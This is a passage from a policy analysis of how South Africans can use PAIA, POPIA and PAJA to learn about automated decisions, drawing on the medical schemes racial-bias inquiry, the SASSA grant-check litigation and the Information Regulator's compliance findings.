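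Lending decisions also involve more than one organisation. A credit bureau compiles the borrower's history, and a bank applies its own criteria to it. Suppose the bureau still lists a debt the borrower has paid. The borrower needs the bureau's file to find the mistake and the bank's criteria to learn whether it mattered. They could request both under section 50, relying on their right under POPIA to correct inaccurate information. The file should be fairly easy to get. The bank would probably call its criteria a trade secret, and the borrower could not argue, as one could against the health department, that the bank was hiding public business behind a private contract.

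### The medical schemes inquiry

An inquiry into medical schemes, the funds that pay their members' healthcare bills, shows what outsiders can learn when companies do not fully disclose their software. The schemes' regulator, the Council for Medical Schemes, commissioned the inquiry in 2019 after Black practitioners complained that schemes were unfairly targeting them in investigations of fraud, waste and abuse. About 90% of the complaints concerned Discovery Health, Medscheme and the Government Employees Medical Scheme (GEMS).

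All three used algorithms to flag practices whose claims looked unusual. The *Interim Report of the Section 59 Investigation Panel* by Ngcukaitobi, Hassim and Williams (2021) describes how GEMS left this analysis entirely to another company, Metropolitan Health. Metropolitan used a "global software product" with built-in algorithms, which ranked each practice against its peers. GEMS told the panel that the software sometimes considered a practice's location, but in an interview with the panel's statistician, GEMS and Metropolitan said that nobody used that function. Accounts also conflicted on whether the software chose the targets or mainly followed up tip-offs.

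This is a practical problem for anyone making a PAIA request, because a scheme that does not understand its own software may hold few documents that explain it. Metropolitan was a contractor, so its records should count as the scheme's. The product's maker might have been only a seller, in which case its technical documents could be out of reach.

Ngcukaitobi and colleagues found no explicit racial bias in the algorithms, but they could judge only what the schemes had disclosed about how the software worked. The schemes said their systems used practice numbers and did not record race. But the statistician, Dr Kimmie, estimated the race of practitioners and compared the results of investigations between January 2012 and June 2019. Across the three organisations, Black practitioners were 1.4 times as likely as others to receive a finding of fraud, waste or abuse. The organisations' own experts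 produced different estimates, most lower.

| Organisation | Extra likelihood of a finding against Black practitioners, panel's figure | Figure from the organisation's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 35% | 36%, or 9% after adjusting for other factors |
| GEMS | 80% | 47% |
| Medscheme | 330% | 35% |

The panel did not find Discovery's adjustment credible and concluded that the outcomes amounted to unfair racial discrimination. Its final report confirmed this in 2025. The industry still disputes the finding. Business Day's *Discovery hits back at section 59 report calling findings flawed and unscientific* (2025) quotes the Health Funders Association as objecting that the panel had not identified one practitioner whom a scheme investigated or punished without cause. In Moonstone's *BHF and Discovery challenge section 59 report’s conclusions*, Discovery says that several independent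 reviews since 2019 found no explicit or implicit bias. The association's objection does not refute the statistics, because a scheme could have grounds for every investigation it opens and still overlook similar conduct by white practitioners. The dispute about the size of the gap is more serious, since 9% and 35% would call for rather different responses.

The evidence of bias came from records of outcomes, so nobody had to read the code. A request for totals by type of practice and year would probably meet fewer trade-secret objections than a request for the algorithm. The totals alone would not be enough, though, because the schemes held no data on practitioners' race and the statistician had to estimate it.

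Section 71 of POPIA would probably not help the practitioners, because the panel found that a person always intervened somewhere in the process. But the panel also concluded that a scheme exercises a public power when it claws back money from practitioners, and that PAJA therefore applies. The panel was not a court, and no scheme is bound to accept its reading. If a court agreed with it, practitioners could demand written reasons. They could also argue that the scheme is a public body under PAIA for its claw-back records, and so avoid the section 50 test.

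Medical schemes have a respectable reason to keep their fraud-detection algorithms secret, because a dishonest practitioner who knows the thresholds can stay just below them. The final report nevertheless described the algorithms as "black boxes" to both practitioners and regulators, according to Moonstone's *Panel upholds findings of racial bias in medical scheme fraud investigations*. The panel proposed giving the Council for Medical Schemes full access to the algorithms and their inputs, with legislation to compel schemes that did not grant it voluntarily. Medical Brief reported that in July 2025 the health minister went further and called for "complete transparency" about the schemes' algorithms and AI programs. Parliament of South Africa (2025) announced that its health committee would ask legal advisers to help draft recommendations for changing the law.

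Giving the regulator access would let an expert test the software without teaching anyone how to evade it, but practitioners would have to trust a regulator that had itself been unable to see inside these systems. Practitioners could receive some information directly. Ngcukaitobi and colleagues noted that none of the schemes gave practitioners the method for calculating how much money to claw back, and said it should be easily available before any negotiation. Schemes apply that method only after flagging someone, so publishing it would reveal little about how to avoid detection.

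## What happens when people try to find out about automated decisions

Razzano and her co-authors based their arguments mainly on what access laws permit. The evidence on what people get when they ask for information comes from others, chiefly researchers, a High Court judge, the Information Regulator and campaign groups. None of them set out to test her approach, but their findings are relevant to whether it works.

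### ALT Advisory's requests in 2022

In 2022 researchers at ALT Advisory, a South African firm, asked 14 leading companies in finance, retail and e-commerce how they used AI to profile customers. The team chose companies where at least one of them was a customer, so they could ask about their own data using the procedures in both POPIA and PAIA (Davis and Hunter, 2022, *Testing the transparency gap in AI and data protection*). They sent the same query to the departments of Home Affairs and Health.

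Nearly a third of the companies (about four) never replied, and only half (about seven) gave a substantive answer. The financial firms generally confirmed that they used automated processing, but so vaguely that the researchers learned nothing useful about what had happened to their data. One major bank sent the query to its fraud department, and another briefly passed it to someone in human resources. Of the two government departments, Home Affairs had not added data protection procedures to its PAIA manual, and Health had not published a manual.

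The exercise was small and is now four years old. Davis and Hunter do not describe complaining to the Regulator about any of the companies that did not reply, so their results show what a first request gets. A persistent requester might get more, but most customers don't know the law as well as Davis and Hunter did and might get less.

They also point out a basic flaw in section 71 of POPIA, which restricts decisions based solely on automated profiling. The Act does not oblige anyone to tell a person that software made such a decision. A borrower may get the same refusal letter whether a clerk or a program turned them down, and so can't tell whether section 71 applies. If a shop's software decides not to offer a customer credit, the customer may get no letter at all and has no refusal to query. PAIA is little help, because someone who has never heard of a scoring tool can only ask for everything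 about automated decisions, and a request that broad is easy to misdirect or answer with generalities.

### The social relief of distress grant

Applicants for the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant know a little more than those bank customers, because published regulations allow SASSA to check their means against databases and with banks. The government introduced the grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month to adults under 60 with monthly incomes of R624 or less.

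Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, describes how the system works. People apply online, declare that they have too little to live on and answer a questionnaire. SASSA then runs two checks. One searches for signs of income or other support in government databases, including those of the tax authority, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and Home Affairs. The other adds up the money that entered the applicant's bank account that month. If the total is above R624, SASSA refuses the grant. If the two checks disagree, the bank check prevails.

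Both checks go wrong in predictable ways. People stay on a database after they have lost the job or finished the course that put them there. The bank check counts every deposit as income, including loans and money the applicant is holding for someone else. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that without human review the system cannot capture how people with informal livelihoods live. The organisations that sued the state cited a 2021 estimate that the system was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%, partly because the unemployment data were more than a year old.

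The checks do not account for everyone who lost out. According to figures in the judgment, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million between March and April 2022, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. SASSA approved about 69% of applications in both months, so approvals fell because fewer people applied. In The Conversation's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley blames the updated digital process for the drastic fall in successful applicants in 2022, but the government had also cut the income threshold that April from R595 to R350, before litigation led it to raise the figure to R624. People deterred from applying by an online form or a low threshold never receive a decision whose reasons they could request.

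In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala declared both checks unconstitutional. The parties accepted that the databases were unreliable, and he thought it "absurd" to expect poor applicants to keep the government's own records up to date. He described the bank check as fully automated, unfair and unreasonable, and said SASSA had called it a blunt instrument in its own reports. He ordered the state to accept applications in person and let people bring new evidence on appeal. He also limited "income" to regular money from work, business or investments.

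The two organisations that brought the case, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, won without seeing any code. They relied on the regulations, outside research and uncontradicted sworn statements from people SASSA had refused. The judgment does not mention PAIA. The Treasury complained that the organisations had avoided a formal review, in which the state would have produced a record and its reasons. That is the Rule 53 route Razzano discussed during the lockdown. Twala answered that the state had had ample opportunity to explain itself in its affidavits. He quoted an earlier Constitutional Court ruling that a government defending a social policy must disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice. So litigation can force an explanation, but this case took 18 months to reach a first judgment.

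The state appealed. Twala granted leave in March 2025 (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*), and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, counsel for SASSA told the court that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". Counsel conceded that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their information corrected.

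The two organisations disputed that appeals work. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that they cited a 33% rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases and a 99% rejection rate on appeal. These are one party's figures, but if they are even roughly right, appeals are correcting very few of the errors. The rule against new evidence would help to explain why, since the appeal tribunal had to decide on the information the applicant had first supplied.

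SASSA's argument from scale is serious, because no agency could interview 15 million people every month. But it is a much weaker argument against giving people information, since software that can check 15 million people can presumably also tell each of them which check they failed.

Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled on 25 November 2026. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. The social development department had a permanent replacement ready for Cabinet, but the Treasury insisted that it wait for the judgment. SASSA was still running its monthly bank checks in August.

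### An illustration: one refused applicant

Nomsa is an invented applicant, and her case is based on an interpretation of the three statutes, not on anything SASSA has done. She is 40, has no job and shares her bank account with her mother, who has no account of her own. In June a relative deposits R900 in the account for her mother's medicine. The bank check counts the money as Nomsa's income, so SASSA refuses her grant. The message on her phone says only that she has another source of income.

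Nomsa can ask for written reasons under PAJA. A good answer would tell her that she failed the bank check and that the figure was R900. But SASSA has 90 days to give its reasons, and the grant regulations give her only 90 days from the decision to appeal. Even if she asks on the first day, the reasons may not arrive until the last day for appealing, so she would be wise to appeal without them. Even with the reasons, she could not have added a letter from her mother under the rule that Twala struck down. SASSA might also reply only that the bank check had found other income. She would then have to go to court over a R370 grant and argue that this reason was inadequate.

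A request under section 23 of POPIA should get her the file SASSA holds on her, including whatever it learned from the bank and the databases. This would be very useful if the problem were an old employment record, because she could ask for a correction. In her case the data are accurate, since R900 did arrive. The mistake is in the rule that treats that money as her income, and her file may not contain the rule.

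Nomsa could also try section 71 of POPIA. Twala's finding that the bank check is fully automated would help her show that the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. SASSA could still argue that checking someone's deposits is not profiling. It could also argue that the regulations authorise the decision and that the appeal protects her interests. No court seems to have settled these points for the grant. If the regulations do authorise the decision, SASSA may not owe her an account of the "underlying logic".

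The rule itself is the kind of record that PAIA covers. Nomsa could request the specification for the bank check, SASSA's agreements with the banks, and any tests of how often the check wrongly counts other money as income. SASSA would probably object that disclosure would help people cheat. If it relied on confidentiality clauses in the bank agreements, she could cite the 2023 vaccine judgment, in which the High Court refused to let a department use such clauses to avoid disclosure. SASSA could take up to 60 days to answer. If it refused, her next step would seem to be the Regulator, which has no deadline, because SASSA is a statutory agency and not a department.

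If the specification arrived, it would show that the software counts every deposit, whatever it is for. A lawyer or campaign group could use that on behalf of many applicants, but it would not overturn Nomsa's refusal, because PAIA gives people access to records and cannot change decisions about grants. Meanwhile, SASSA would have kept making a new decision about her every month, perhaps based on different deposits.

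### How well organisations comply

All of this depends on the organisation answering. The Information Regulator's latest assessment, for 2024/25, covered 80 bodies, but not SASSA. The public bodies were state-owned companies, legislatures and constitutional institutions, and the private ones were law firms, medical schemes and three social media or internet companies. Officials checked whether each body had the documents and staff that PAIA requires, but not how it answered requests.

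| What the Regulator checked | Public bodies (of 40) | Private bodies (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Had compiled a PAIA manual | 39 | 37 |
| Manual met the Act's requirements | 2 | 10 |
| Manual was on the body's website | 25 | 29 |
| Had filed an annual report for 2022/23 | 16 | 15 |
| Had the official guide to PAIA available | 17 | 26 |

The two public bodies with compliant manuals were the Electoral Commission and the Public Service Commission. Eight of the 20 medical schemes had compliant manuals, including GEMS but not Discovery. Only two of the 17 law firms did, although some of the others sell advice on these laws. Google's and TikTok's manuals did not comply, and Facebook's South African arm had only a draft.

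A manual can fail for a minor omission, so these figures do not mean that 95% of public bodies would mishandle a request. The missing annual reports are probably a more serious problem, because bodies must use them to report how they dealt with requests. Six national departments filed none, including Home Affairs, whose database SASSA uses to check grant applicants. Without the reports, it is hard to know how often requests succeed.

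In *Access to Information in the Climate, Energy and Environmental Space* (Nkamisa, Dladla and Scher, 2025), a coalition of civil society organisations told the Regulator about receiving replies to their requests well past the 30-day limit and refusals that consisted of little more than the word "confidential". The coalition also complained that organisations overuse commercial confidentiality as a ground for refusal and cite POPIA to refuse PAIA requests.

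In one of their examples, two groups asked the environment department for records of its meetings with four private entities. The department released most of the records but withheld those of two meetings with one entity. It told the groups to get that entity's consent themselves and prove that they had asked for it. After the groups disputed this in writing, the department released redacted copies. In another case, the state electricity company Eskom refused to release a pricing agreement with a smelter, even though the Supreme Court of Appeal had already ordered the release of materially the same information to a media company.

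These complaints come from campaigners, concern energy rather than algorithms, and are not a random sample of requests. But the same excuses would easily apply to decision software, since a supplier's scoring rules are commercially sensitive and a database of applicants is full of personal information. Nkamisa and colleagues also show that persistence often works. Several groups got at least part of what they wanted, usually after months of letters that someone like Nomsa would struggle to write.

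### Reform and enforcement in 2026

In a January 2026 interview with TechCentral, Mukelani Dimba, the Regulator's acting executive for education and communication, said that PAIA needs substantial reform and does not give the Regulator sufficient enforcement powers. He wanted Parliament to bring PAIA into line with POPIA on corrective action. Since the Regulator can already issue enforcement notices under PAIA, he may have meant something like the administrative fines that POPIA allows. New powers would not fix the Regulator's delays, which he said were caused by having too few staff to meet demand.

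When asked about AI systems that make decisions using personal data, Dimba talked about building privacy protections into them and working with industry. He did not mention using PAIA to find out how they work.

The Regulator has nevertheless used its existing powers this year. Michalsons' *Access to Information*, a law firm's running summary, records that on 22 May the Regulator issued an enforcement notice against the mining company Sibanye-Stillwater, which had refused to release reports on its compliance with its social and labour plan. On 8 June the Regulator directed the Gauteng health department to disclose records about the investigation into the assassination of Babita Deokaran. It was also investigating the Gauteng premier's refusal to give an opposition party 177 forensic reports, and had found in a preliminary report that his reasons were inadequate.

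The courts have also helped requesters. Michalsons reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal ordered Eskom to give its coal and diesel contracts to the campaign group AfriForum. None of these cases concerned an algorithm. The Sibanye notice is perhaps the most relevant to software, because the dispute was over a private company's commercial information, and a supplier would describe its scoring rules the same way.

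### Enforcing PAIA or adding new duties

South Africa still had no national AI policy in November 2026. A draft existed by April, when TechCentral ran an article calling it "a bureaucrat's dream". Razzano and her co-authors argued in 2024 that governments should not overlook their existing laws, and for now South Africans have little else to use. PAIA, PAJA and POPIA apply with or without a policy, but none of them sets a general duty to announce decision software, test it or list it in a public register. A policy alone would not create an enforceable duty either, because Parliament would still have to put it into law.

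Weak compliance could be a reason to enforce PAIA properly before adding new duties. The right already exists, the courts have read it generously, and more staff at the Regulator would help every requester, including those with no interest in software. New duties would also fall on the same organisations. A public register of algorithms would resemble a PAIA manual, since each body would have to describe what it has and keep the description up to date. Of the 39 manuals public bodies had compiled, 37 did not meet the Act's requirements, and these bodies may not take more care over a register.

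The argument for new duties is that PAIA depends on somebody asking, however well the Regulator enforces it. Only about 49% of respondents in the Regulator's most recent survey were aware of PAIA and POPIA, according to Dimba, and far fewer can know which software their bank or a government agency uses. A duty to notify people would reach all of them when they need the information. It would also remove the flaw that Davis and Hunter found in section 71, because people would know they had a decision to challenge. A register like the one Chile recommends would mostly serve journalists and campaign groups. It would be easier to police than PAIA's duty to answer, since anyone could check whether a known system was listed.

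Notification looks like the more useful of the two new duties for grants, and it should cost little where an agency already sends each applicant a decision. SASSA's message could name the check the applicant failed, the amount or database entry behind it, and how to dispute it. Nomsa would have gained more from that extra line in June than from a PAIA response that arrived on time in July, provided someone at SASSA could then read her reply and change the decision.
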